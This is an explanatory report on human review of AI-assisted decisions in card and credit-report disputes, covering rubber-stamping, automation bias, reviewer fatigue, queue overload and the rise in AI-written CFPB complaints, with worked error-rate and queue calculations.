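Visa and the software company ServiceNow have built a system that falls between summary and recommendation. It sorts and prioritizes incoming disputes and handles documentation. According to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*, the system's AI agents analyze current and past data for the human agent and do not resolve disputes themselves. But Vidya Balakrishnan, who heads financial services at ServiceNow, told the newspaper that the system looks at the consumer's history and sentiment "to make a recommendation". She also said that AI could automate the whole intake and resolution process.

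Both descriptions could be accurate for different banks, because each bank writes its own instructions or questions for the AI. One bank might ask whether the merchant supplied proof of delivery, and another might ask whether to accept the claim. ServiceNow did not name any bank that uses the product, though Balakrishnan said some were joining.

Reviewers should note that the system's data include how many disputes the consumer has filed over a given period and other details of her history with the bank. Banks have reason to look for abuse, and a long series of claims may point to it, but that is evidence about the consumer rather than the charge. If a reviewer sees that this is her fourth dispute of the year and only then reads the cancellation email, they may give the email too little weight.

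### What Yonder reports

Yonder, a British company that offers reward credit and debit cards, has the most detailed public account of case-by-case approval in disputes. All the figures come from Shew, who works for the company that supplied the system.

Before the change, a specialist copied the transcript of the customer's conversation into an AI assistant, pasted the resulting classification into a ticket, and wrote to the customer through a separate tool. The specialist repeated these steps for each new document. A dispute took five to seven days on average, and up to nine when volumes were high. Shew reports that under the new process, disputes close in two days and human review takes 24 hours instead of five days. Four in five cases reach the specialists with complete evidence, and customer satisfaction with disputes is above 90 percent.

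If accurate, these are large improvements, and faster answers matter a lot to someone waiting for a refund. They do not measure what AI adds to unaided human work, because Yonder's specialists already used AI to classify disputes. The gain seems to come largely from asking for missing evidence at once and no longer copying text between systems.

The figures also don't measure the quality of review. The twenty-four hours a case spends at the review step include any waiting, so a specialist could spend twenty minutes or twenty seconds reading it. Shew gives no override or error rate. High satisfaction is no substitute for these rates, because a consumer who receives a refund she was not owed is likely to be satisfied too.

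Investigating more cases could increase the number of false rejections. Shew writes that cases which used to be "risk-accepted", because no analyst had time for them, now get a full investigation. "Risk-accepted" presumably means that the lender absorbed the loss and let the consumer keep the money. An investigation can end in a refusal, and some refusals will be wrong.

Yonder's results cover only part of what US law treats as a billing error. Gradient Labs sends unauthorized payments to a separate fraud process and does not count them as disputes, so its system handles cases where consumers recognize the transaction but object to it. Shew recommends starting with one common type of dispute, such as canceled subscriptions, and testing the AI on past cases before it handles live ones. That test measures agreement with earlier staff decisions, so if staff rejected a certain kind of valid claim,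 an AI system that does the same will score well.

### When review reduces errors

A short calculation shows why an approval step does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Let p be the AI error rate, the share of proposals that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and f the false override rate, the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change. Wrong outcomes then come from two sources, the mistakes that reviewers miss and the mistakes that they introduce:

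final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. In 10,000 disputes with p = 4% and f = 1%, the AI makes 400 wrong proposals and 9,600 correct ones, and reviewers change 96 of the correct ones to wrong ones.

| Detection rate (d) | AI mistakes corrected | AI mistakes missed | Correct proposals spoiled | Final wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
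| 50% | 200 | 200 | 96 | 296 |
| 24% | 96 | 304 | 96 | 400 |
| 20% | 80 | 320 | 96 | 416 |

Reviewers who catch half of the AI's mistakes reduce wrong outcomes by about a quarter, but those who catch only a fifth cause more wrong outcomes than the AI would have produced alone, and the lender also pays for their time.

Review breaks even when corrections equal new mistakes, so pd = (1 − p)f, or d = (1 − p)f/p, which is 24% in the example. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right. With d = 50%, reviewers override 296 proposals and are right about 200 of them. With d = 20%, they override 176 and are right about only 80. Neither a high nor a low override rate is proof of good review.

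The break-even point rises sharply when the AI improves. If p falls from 4 to 1 percent and f stays the same, reviewers have to catch 99 percent of the mistakes to break even. Reviewers who catch half of them, which was enough to help before, would now turn 100 wrong outcomes into 149. A lender that adopts a better model should therefore not assume that its old approval step still helps. Requiring reviewers to cite a document for every override might reduce careless overrides, and halving f to 0.5 percent would lower the break-even point in the original example to 12 percent. However, the requirement could also discourage justified overrides and lower d.

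The formula counts a false rejection and a false acceptance as equally bad. Counting them separately can change the conclusion. Suppose the AI proposes rejecting 4,000 of the 10,000 disputes, 300 of them wrongly, and accepting the other 6,000, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers again have d = 20% and f = 1%.

If weak reviewers check every case, they correct 60 of the 300 false rejections but also reject 59 valid claims that the AI would have accepted, which leaves 299 false rejections. If they check only the proposed rejections, the number falls to 240, because they can't overturn a correct acceptance. False acceptances rise from 100 to 137, but the total number of errors in this example is 377, compared with 416 when they check every case. This result depends on the AI being wrong far more often when it proposes a rejection than when it proposes an acceptance, which a lender would have to check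 for its own system.

The calculation also takes p, d and f as given. In practice, d is the hardest to know, and it may drop for reasons largely unrelated to a reviewer's ability, such as a habit of trusting the AI or a long queue.

### Reviewers in German consumer lending

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how people and automated recommendations interact in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about €1 million. The team held a roundtable with 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counselors, researchers, and representatives of the credit bureau Schufa and the German financial regulator. The team coded the transcripts and used them to map who influences a loan decision and at what point.

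The lenders' software shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software has produced no clear answer, and the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the software. Only the green and red cases therefore resemble per-case approval. According to the interviewees, the software applied rules set by management and did not use machine learning.

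The interviews contain examples of mistakes that a person can catch. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension would start, but the software treated him as an applicant with no income. Another banker recalled that staff manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave because the case did not fit the system. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to the nine roles for human reviewers listed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors. That list also includes purposes that the error formula leaves out, such as accountability and respect for the dignity of the person affected.

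Human judgment also worked against applicants. The same kind of adviser who praised it for unusual cases complained about colleagues who refused a sound customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would turn down a consumer loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good. In the formula's terms, the severance case is a detection, and the refusals may be false overrides. The interviews cannot show whether detections or false overrides are more common. Züger and colleagues did not measure error rates and left a comparison with full automation to later research.

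Reviewers need to understand how a system works to know where to look for its mistakes, and some people in the study misunderstood the software. Employees who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Even some experts directly involved in lending overestimated what it could do. The adviser in the severance case could correct the software because he knew it couldn't take a future pension into account. A reviewer of disputes would similarly need to know whether the AI reads attachments or only the consumer's message.

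Front-desk advisers also helped applicants enter their information correctly. One banking expert complained that online applications had no free-text field, so a customer with unusual circumstances could not explain them. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave the applicant as the only person who supplies and checks the data. The same could happen in disputes when AI takes over intake. A specialist who reviews the case at the end may never learn that the consumer had a better document but did not know it mattered.

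Loan decisions are an imperfect comparison for disputes because a lender must forecast whether someone will repay, while most disputes concern something that has already happened, such as a delivery or a cancellation. A bank also eventually finds out which of its approved loans defaulted, but if a consumer gives up after a valid dispute is rejected, the reviewer who approved the rejection never learns that it was wrong. The interviewees greatly valued years of experience, but experience may teach a dispute reviewer much less if the lender does not check old cases.

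## Why reviewers approve without checking

Rubber-stamping means approving a case without examining it, which is a different failure from reading the whole file and still approving the wrong outcome. It has at least four causes. Reviewers may trust the AI's answer instead of checking for themselves, or they may see so few mistakes that they stop looking for them. The employer may allow too little time for each case. Reviewers may also become less careful as requests for approval accumulate, a pattern known as consent fatigue. A lender needs to know which cause applies, since extra time will not help a reviewer who believes the AI has already checked everything. The evidence on time pressure comes from credit-report disputes, while the evidence on the other causes comes mostly from medicine, business lending and laboratory experiments.

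### Quotas and time pressure

The closest record of perfunctory review predates modern AI. The National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice*, first issued in January 2009, collects testimony and internal manuals from lawsuits against the three large US credit bureaus. Experian paid bonuses for output. To qualify, an employee handling fraud and identity theft claims, the most difficult kind, had to process at least 98.25 disputes a day, or 13.1 an hour, which left about four and a half minutes for each. TransUnion required 10 to 14 letters an hour before it moved the work to a contractor in India. Bureau employees in other lawsuits testified to quotas of one dispute every four or six minutes.

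The bureaus also found ways to pay less for each dispute. Until mid-2004, Equifax still handled some disputes itself, spending an average of $4.67 on each. A contractor in Jamaica then did the work for $1.08, and a later one in the Philippines did it for 57 cents a letter, no matter how many accounts the letter disputed. TransUnion paid its Indian contractor $8.00 an hour, which comes to between 57 and 80 cents a letter at the pace TransUnion had required of its own staff.

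An Experian employee said that if a dispute letter arrived with nearly 60 pages of supporting documents, she would find the consumer's file, highlight the disputed account and choose a reason from a list. An Equifax vice president testified that staff at the company's contractor in the Philippines did not call or email consumers or lenders, and had no way to forward the consumer's documents. A former dispute processor at TransUnion agreed that she made no judgment about whether an account belonged to the consumer. These workers lacked both the time and the authority to decide disputes, so a lower quota alone might have changed little.

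Lenders' staff had similar instructions. A Capital One employee testified that the bureaus told the bank's staff to "make our system look like your system" and discouraged them from pulling statements. GE Money Bank confirmed a couple's bad debt on the day TransUnion asked about it, although its own records showed that the couple had paid the $222.22 by phone.

*Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) quotes a later example from Chrysler Financial. The company sued Gary Sullivan over a debt and lost, but kept reporting the debt through 21 disputes. In 2015 the employee who had processed his dispute testified that she looked at the account status, the contract and the application. She did not read the notes on the account, because the company had trained her not to. She also did not know whether there was any way to open the image attached to the dispute form.

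The bureaus were able to handle disputes more carefully. Each kept a list of "VIP" consumers, such as celebrities and politicians, whose disputes went to senior employees.

Consumers' lawyers gathered most of this testimony for lawsuits, an advocacy group selected it, and none of it gives the share of disputes that staff decided wrongly. The workers also weren't reviewing AI proposals. But the testimony shows that companies legally required to investigate disputes set up human review so that staff could meet their targets fastest by confirming the existing entry. A lender that pays reviewers per case closed would create the same incentive, since approving a proposal takes one click and overriding it requires searching the file.

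Giving reviewers more authority on paper may not be enough to make them check. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2015 settlement with state attorneys general required a bureau that did not plan to make a change a consumer requested to send her documents to an agent who had discretion to make it. Ten years later, the CFPB's order against Equifax still described the bureau as accepting most furnishers' answers without review.

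### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees "reject: delivery confirmed" before opening the file starts with an answer and reads to see whether anything contradicts it. A delivery record with the right date may then seem enough, even if the address on it belongs to someone else. The reviewer may also assume there is nothing to find if the AI raises no concern. Reviewers can over-rely on algorithmic advice in this way even when they keep formal authority over the decision, as Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a philosophical paper that summarizes the research.

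In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on the automated checking of clinical notes. In the earlier invented example, where the AI made 400 mistakes in 10,000 disputes, reviewers with that detection rate would read all 10,000 files and still leave between 363 and 396 wrong outcomes.

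These figures show how much the doctors missed but not why. People also overlook mistakes in colleagues' messages, so researchers would have to give the same drafts to doctors who believed a person had written them to isolate automation bias.

A second AI assigned to check the first may miss evidence that the first left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models were worse at noticing what a clinical note left out than at finding mistakes in what it contained, while doctors missed both kinds of error about equally. The result for omissions matters most for reviewers who see only the AI's summary of the evidence.

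A better AI system can make its reviewer less useful, as the earlier error formula implies. Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies of people working with AI and found that the combination did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI outperformed that person; otherwise, the combination did better than either alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey in arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without evidence that the human has any effect.

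The survey's standard is demanding because a reviewer and an AI system fail it if they do worse together than the AI alone, even if they do better than the reviewer would unaided. But a lender that already has the AI is choosing whether to use it with or without a reviewer, so for that lender the AI alone is the right comparison.

### Rare errors

Reviewers are also more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people searched images for target objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

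People may miss rare targets in image searches because they learn how long a search usually needs to be. If most images contain nothing, they give up sooner, often without looking at the part of the image where the target is. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low "quitting threshold". People may also fall into a habit of pressing the key for "nothing here", or their attention may drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

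Training does not remove the effect. Radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their targets can be extremely rare. A radiologist in North America who reads 1,000 screening mammograms can expect to encounter three or four cancers, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

An AI system that is wrong in 1 to 4 percent of disputes would put its reviewers in the range where people in laboratory search experiments do badly. Even so, a more accurate system would leave the lender with fewer undetected mistakes. If reviewers performed exactly like Wolfe's participants, an AI that was wrong half the time would leave 350 undetected mistakes in 10,000 disputes, while one that was wrong 1 percent of the time would leave 30. The review would be less valuable in the second case, because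 people would examine 10,000 files to correct 70 of them, or one in every 143.

The comparison with disputes is loose. A searcher knows what a knife looks like on a scan, but a wrong proposal has no standard appearance. The error may lie in a date in an attachment or in a missing document. Finding it takes reading and reasoning, which could make the effect stronger or weaker than it is for images. The explanation that searchers quit early still seems likely to apply, since a reviewer who has opened forty attachments without finding a problem has little reason to open the next one.

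### Decision fatigue and consent fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many hard decisions in a row wears people down, so they increasingly choose whatever takes the least effort. Consent fatigue is narrower and concerns repeated requests for approval. The best evidence on decision fatigue from banking is *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), which studied 30 credit officers at a large bank who decided whether to ease the terms of business loans. In March 2016 the officers made 26,501 of these decisions, an average of 46 a day each, and approved about 40 percent.

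A typical request had a 36.3 percent chance of approval before 11 a.m. and a chance 4.2 percentage points lower between 1 and 2 p.m. Approvals recovered in mid-afternoon, when most officers had probably had lunch, then fell after 5 p.m. to 3.8 points below the morning level. Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the easy default. They estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided every case as they did before 11 a.m., and that the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 that month.

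The bank's software assigned the cases, so officers could not save the difficult ones for later. But Baer and Schnall did not know when officers took breaks, and the time of day is an indirect measure of fatigue. The effect was also small compared with the differences between officers. The odds of approval fell by about 17 percent in the worst hour, while seven officers had odds of approval that differed from those of a colleague at the same level of seniority by a factor of almost three or more. In a similar system, a consumer would have more reason to worry about which officer reviewed her case than about the time of day.

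A stricter test in another field found no evidence of decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses who assess callers to Sweden's medical advice line. A journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they ran the final analysis, so they could not pick a comparison because it gave a striking result. They compared calls taken at the same time of day by nurses near the end of a morning shift and nurses who had just started an afternoon shift. They also compared calls before and after breaks.

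Tired nurses did not choose their own most common urgency rating more often, although the researchers had predicted they would. The prediction came from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the effort of gathering information against its benefit. If fatigue makes gathering information harder, people should gather less and rely more on what they already expect. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no difference as under the predicted difference.

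The theory predicts that a reviewer who expects the AI to be right will approve its proposals. The Swedish result is a good reason not to take that prediction for granted. But a reviewer can click through proposals without engaging with anyone, unlike a nurse with a caller on the line. Financial analysts may be a closer comparison. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 386,924 forecasts, which found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day and tended to herd, or move toward other analysts' forecasts. Herding resembles adopting an answer that someone else has supplied.

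Clinical reminders provide more direct evidence on repeated requests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made primary care clinicians 30 percent less likely to accept reminders, and repeats of the same reminder reduced acceptance further. Workload by itself had no clear effect. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert, so the problem seems to have been repetition and clutter more than weariness.

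Inattention is the easiest response for a reviewer, as it is for a clinician who gets a reminder. But a reviewer's inattention lets the AI's proposal take effect, while ignoring a reminder leaves the treatment unchanged.

Permission prompts in AI software resemble per-case approval, because the user has to agree before the AI acts. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming tool approved 93 percent of these prompts. This figure doesn't show that users became less careful, since that would require following the same users over time. Programmers also usually want the action they asked for, and they often find out quickly when something goes wrong, whereas a dispute reviewer may never find out.

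### When a high approval rate is deserved

Reviewers may approve nearly everything because their AI system is nearly always right. If the AI is wrong in 4 percent of disputes, a perfect reviewer approves 96 percent of its proposals, while a reviewer who never opens a file approves 100 percent. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes and wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct proposals approves 97 percent. A lender could not confidently tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates, particularly over a few hundred cases.

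A high approval rate is consistent with both careful review and rubber-stamping. To tell them apart, the lender has to find out what reviewers do when the AI's proposed decision is wrong, for instance by placing cases with known errors in the queue. Records of time spent and documents opened can settle only the extreme cases. A reviewer who approves a 60-page file in ten seconds hasn't read it, but a record of ten minutes doesn't show that the reviewer spent them reading.

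Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. Suppose reviewers had to override 4 percent of proposals, to match the AI's error rate, and met the target by choosing cases at random. In 10,000 disputes, they would correct 16 mistakes and overturn 384 correct proposals, nearly doubling the number of wrong outcomes from 400 to 768.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Designs that interrupt quick agreement are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. One required participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation to the suggestion did, but participants gave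 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Reviewers dislike deciding before they see the AI's recommendation, and the lender also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. The lender could limit this loss by requiring an independent decision only when the AI proposes to reject a claim, since a wrong rejection harms the consumer. The reviewer would also need the original documents, because a decision based on an AI-written summary still relies on AI.

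Requiring written reasons is cheaper, but there is less evidence that it works. It may mainly slow people down, and that alone may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets in the laboratory, and that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. A reviewer can write "Evidence supports rejection" without opening the file, so a useful reason probably has to include a specific detail that the AI's summary doesn't already give, such as the date and address on the delivery record.

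Reviewers should have to give a reason for approvals as well as overrides. If only overrides need a reason, the form makes disagreeing with the AI slightly more work than agreeing with it.

Highlighting evidence against the proposal could help reviewers spot contradictions, such as a cancellation email dated before the charge. It is less promising for missing evidence, because the highlighting software must first detect what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for language models' difficulty in detecting omissions, including rewording the instructions and combining several votes. None made detection in individual notes good enough to use, though the paper does not rule out other remedies. For disputes, a simple rule might work better than a language model. It could list every attachment the consumer sent and mark those the AI's summary does not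 cite, leaving the reviewer to open them. This would produce more false leads, since many attachments are irrelevant.

### Changing the work

Showing reviewers errors more often is the remedy with the clearest laboratory support. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including having two people search together, and detection improved only when they inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and gave people feedback. But the bursts also produced more false alarms, which in dispute review would mean reviewers wrongly changing correct proposals.

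Practice bursts can cause enough extra false overrides to cancel the benefit of catching more mistakes. In the invented example, reviewers who caught half of the AI's mistakes left 296 wrong outcomes. If practice bursts raised the detection rate to 70 percent but doubled the false override rate to 2 percent, the total would rise to 312. The bursts might still be worthwhile if most of the extra false overrides favored consumers with small claims and most of the extra detections kept valid claims from being rejected.

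Other ways of keeping people alert have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known cancers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, and a second screener roughly doubles the labor. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though rarity affected performance more than reward did. False feedback can also reduce the effect of rarity, but a lender can hardly mislead its own staff about their mistakes. It could give them true feedback by having someone carefully decide a sample of their cases again.

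Shorter review sessions are easy to arrange, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. Baer and Schnall recommend brief rests but did not test them, and Andersson and colleagues found no difference between nurses' decisions before and after breaks. A lender could limit continuous review at little cost and see whether reviewers catch more errors, though rested reviewers may still not open attachments.

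The evidence on clinical reminders, where repetition caused much of the problem, more directly supports reducing the number of requests. A consumer who disputes the same account with three bureaus may generate three forms, and a lender could show them to one reviewer as a single case with all the documents. This would reduce the number of approvals without leaving any dispute unreviewed. Removing the approval step for simple cases would reduce it further, but then nobody would catch the AI's mistakes in those cases, and reviewers would be left with the harder ones. At the bank that Baer and Schnall studied, an algorithm had already settled 68 percent of that month's requests, and the officers still faced an average of 46 difficult ones a day.

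Where quotas are the cause, the lender has to stop rewarding the number of cases closed and give reviewers enough time to read the evidence, because a better screen will not fix the problem. At Experian's old pace, one employee processed about 98 fraud disputes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. At fifteen minutes per dispute, the same employee would finish 30, and the company would need more than three times as many people to handle the same number of disputes.

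## When the review queue outgrows the staff

When a lender has too few reviewers for the disputes it receives, consumers wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each case. The calculations in this section use invented numbers. The evidence on rising volume comes mostly from complaints to the CFPB about credit bureaus, and the best-documented failure, at Apple Card, predates generative AI.

### How a queue behaves near full capacity

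Suppose a lender receives 500 disputes per working day, each takes 12 minutes to review, and a reviewer has six productive hours a day. The arrival rate is 500 disputes a day, and the service rate, the number one reviewer can finish, is 30. The lender therefore needs 17 reviewers, who can clear 510 disputes a day. Utilization, the share of that capacity that arrivals use, is 98 percent.

A lender that receives an average of 500 disputes a day and has enough reviewers for 510 has almost no room for an uneven week. If only 400 disputes arrive on Monday, the reviewers finish with time left for 110 more. They can't save that time for Tuesday, so if 600 arrive then, 90 remain at the end of the day, even though the average over the two days was 500. On a day when 500 new disputes arrive, the reviewers can clear only ten from the backlog, so clearing all 90 takes nine such days.

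The mathematician John Kingman found an upper limit for the average backlog in such a queue. If arrivals vary independently from day to day with a standard deviation of σ, then

average backlog ≤ σ² / (2 × spare daily capacity)

By Little's law, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case stays open, so a backlog of 500 cases at 500 arrivals a day means an average wait of one day. The table assumes 17 reviewers and a standard deviation of 100 disputes.

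| Average arrivals per day | Utilization | Spare capacity | Average backlog (upper limit) | Average wait in working days (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 78% | 110 | 45 | 0.1 |
| 450 | 88% | 60 | 83 | 0.2 |
| 480 | 94% | 30 | 167 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 98% | 10 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 508 | 99.6% | 2 | 2,500 | 4.9 |

Going from 400 to 450 disputes a day adds little to the wait, but going from 500 to 508 makes it almost five times as long. Waits may be even longer in practice because busy days tend to cluster, for instance after a merchant fails or a data breach becomes public.

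### Four reviewers short

If arrivals rise to 625 a day, the lender needs 21 reviewers. With 17, the backlog grows by 115 cases every day. After 93 working days it holds about 10,700 cases, and a new dispute waits 21 working days, which is roughly a credit bureau's 30-day limit.

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the first late answer goes out around working day 114, more than five months after volume rose. A lender that tracks only missed deadlines would not notice the problem until then, and soon afterward almost every answer would be late. Even if arrivals fell back to 500 on day 93, the original staff would need more than four years to clear the backlog.

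Reviewers can prevent all this by working faster. If they cut each case from 12 minutes to about 9.8, they can clear 625 a day, and the lender meets every deadline without hiring anyone. The easiest way to save those 2.2 minutes is to skip opening the consumer's documents to check the AI's summary. Overload then turns review into rubber-stamping, without any manager telling reviewers to stop checking. If the haste lowered their detection rate from 50 to 20 percent, wrong outcomes in the earlier example of 10,000 disputes would rise from 296 to 416, while the lender's reports would show that it met its deadlines.

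In 2021, the credit bureau TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million line items, according to ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit newsroom. If each worker had 250 working days of six productive hours, that left about 24 seconds per item. Workers presumably never saw many of the items, because software can forward a dispute to the furnisher and record the reply. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since added staff but didn't say how many.

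### What brings more disputes

Complaints to the CFPB rose from 352,400 in 2019 to about 1.7 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The three large bureaus generally treated complaints about inaccurate information as disputes or as requests to block the information, though these figures are not counts of disputes. The number of complaints has probably grown faster than the number of people complaining, because a consumer can name up to four companies in one submission and the CFPB has seen more people file more than once.

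In *LLM Empowered Consumer Dispute Resolution in Credit Bureau*, Kumar and Mathur, who both work at TransUnion, attribute rising dispute volume at the bureaus largely to banking apps that now show consumers their credit reports. People who can see their reports find more mistakes, and also more entries they don't understand.

Credit repair companies charge consumers to challenge negative entries, and software has made each challenge cheaper to produce. One company, NMD (2026), advertises a system that pulls a client's report, identifies "every disputable item" and generates a tailored dispute for each. This is marketing, not evidence of how well the system works or how many clients use it, but it illustrates the imbalance lenders face when software can write another dispute at almost no cost and a reviewer still needs 12 minutes to examine it.

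Wrong answers also create more work. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her, and in January she sued all three bureaus. If her account is right, a correct answer to her first dispute would have spared the bureaus the work that followed.

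A few returning disputes are enough to overload reviewers who are already near capacity. If 500 new disputes arrive each day and a share r of all disputes come back, reviewers face 500/(1 − r) disputes a day. At 2 percent the total is about 510, the most the lender's staff can handle, and at 10 percent it is about 556. Reviewers who hurry may therefore lengthen the queue by rejecting valid disputes that consumers then file again.

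### How much of the increase comes from bots

A CFPB spokesperson told ProPublica that bots and credit repair firms had inundated the complaint system. According to Orrick's summary of the agency's annual report, the CFPB blamed bad actors who use language models and AI agents to send "duplicative and spurious" complaints. Experian argued in a comment letter that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate. These statements don't distinguish between complaints written by AI, complaints filed by software without a person, and complaints that are false. A consumer with a real error on her report may well use a chatbot to write her complaint.

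The best independent data concern who wrote the complaint narratives. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that language models wrote or substantially modified 15.3 percent of them by August 2023, and that the share leveled off at 17.7 percent through August 2024. The same method flagged 1.5 percent of narratives from before ChatGPT's release, so false positives explain little of the result. A related paper, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), describes the data as 687,241 narratives filed from January 2022 to August 2024.

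Complaints nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. If AI wrote 17.7 percent of the 2024 complaints and none of the 2023 complaints, it would account for 37 percent of that growth. This is an upper limit, because AI wrote some complaints in 2023. The estimate also assumes that the narratives are typical of all complaints. The data end before complaints doubled again in 2025, so they cannot be used to test the CFPB's claims about that year.

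Studies of repeated wording in complaints give very different figures. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a fraud-industry blog post, reports that 43 percent of the more than 3.8 million published narratives in its AI-assisted analysis follow templates. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, used repetition to estimate that at least 2 percent of complaints about credit bureaus may be fraudulent. But shared wording is weak evidence that a claim is false, because the CFPB itself offers consumers template letters, as the columnist Sichelman points out.

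The companies' own classifications are no more reliable. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB, about 8 percent of those it had sent them, because they suspected fraud. One bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns. Consumers often complain about all three bureaus at once, so the imbalance probably reflects that bureau's practices more than the complaints themselves. The CFPB has acknowledged that companies used the response categories differently.

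The credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before, according to the CFPB. Such relief includes correcting a report, so these figures are evidence against the view that most complaints were baseless. However, some of the changes may have removed accurate information, and the bureaus did not all define relief in the same way.

Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025. ProPublica found no similar decline at Equifax, which had just accepted a consent order, though a wave of complaints from bots should have affected both companies. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025, which the company linked to a new process for complaints from third parties.

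Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that the AI governance researcher Chris Schmitz attributed the surge to ordinary people finally having the tools to complain, rather than to fraud. The article gives no data to support this, so it is only a reasonable hypothesis. Marcia Tal, who runs a data analytics firm, was more cautious, telling American Banker that legitimate complaints, scams and generative AI were all contributing.

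By 2024, AI was helping to write a substantial minority of complaints, but none of this evidence shows that most complaints were false. Lenders therefore have no good reason to discard disputes because of how they are written. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae showing that AI-assisted complaints are more likely to win relief. Fluent writing may also help a weak claim, however. Filtering disputes by sender has problems too. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' systems for spotting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

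### The Apple Card disputes

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. Apple designed the screens where cardholders reported problems, which Goldman was to investigate. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready". But Apple could seek $25 million from Goldman for each 90-day delay the bank caused.

The CFPB found in its 2024 order that, over more than two years, Goldman failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgments and 145,000 resolution letters on time or at all. The bank also held consumers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorized use before reasonably investigating. The agency blamed widespread errors involving the bank's technology, internal processes and representatives. It did not single out a shortage of reviewers in the order, so hiring more might not have been enough.

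Apple's failure came earlier in the process. In June 2020 it added a second form for some types of dispute. When consumers sent the first message but did not complete the second form, Apple did not pass their disputes to Goldman. The CFPB found that this happened to tens of thousands of disputes that legally counted as billing error notices. Neither company investigated them or contacted the consumers again.

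Those disputes would never have appeared in a count of Goldman's backlog. To catch this kind of failure, a lender has to count both the disputes that consumers start and the disputes that reach a decision, and account for the difference. An AI intake system that waits for a missing document could lose cases in the same way.

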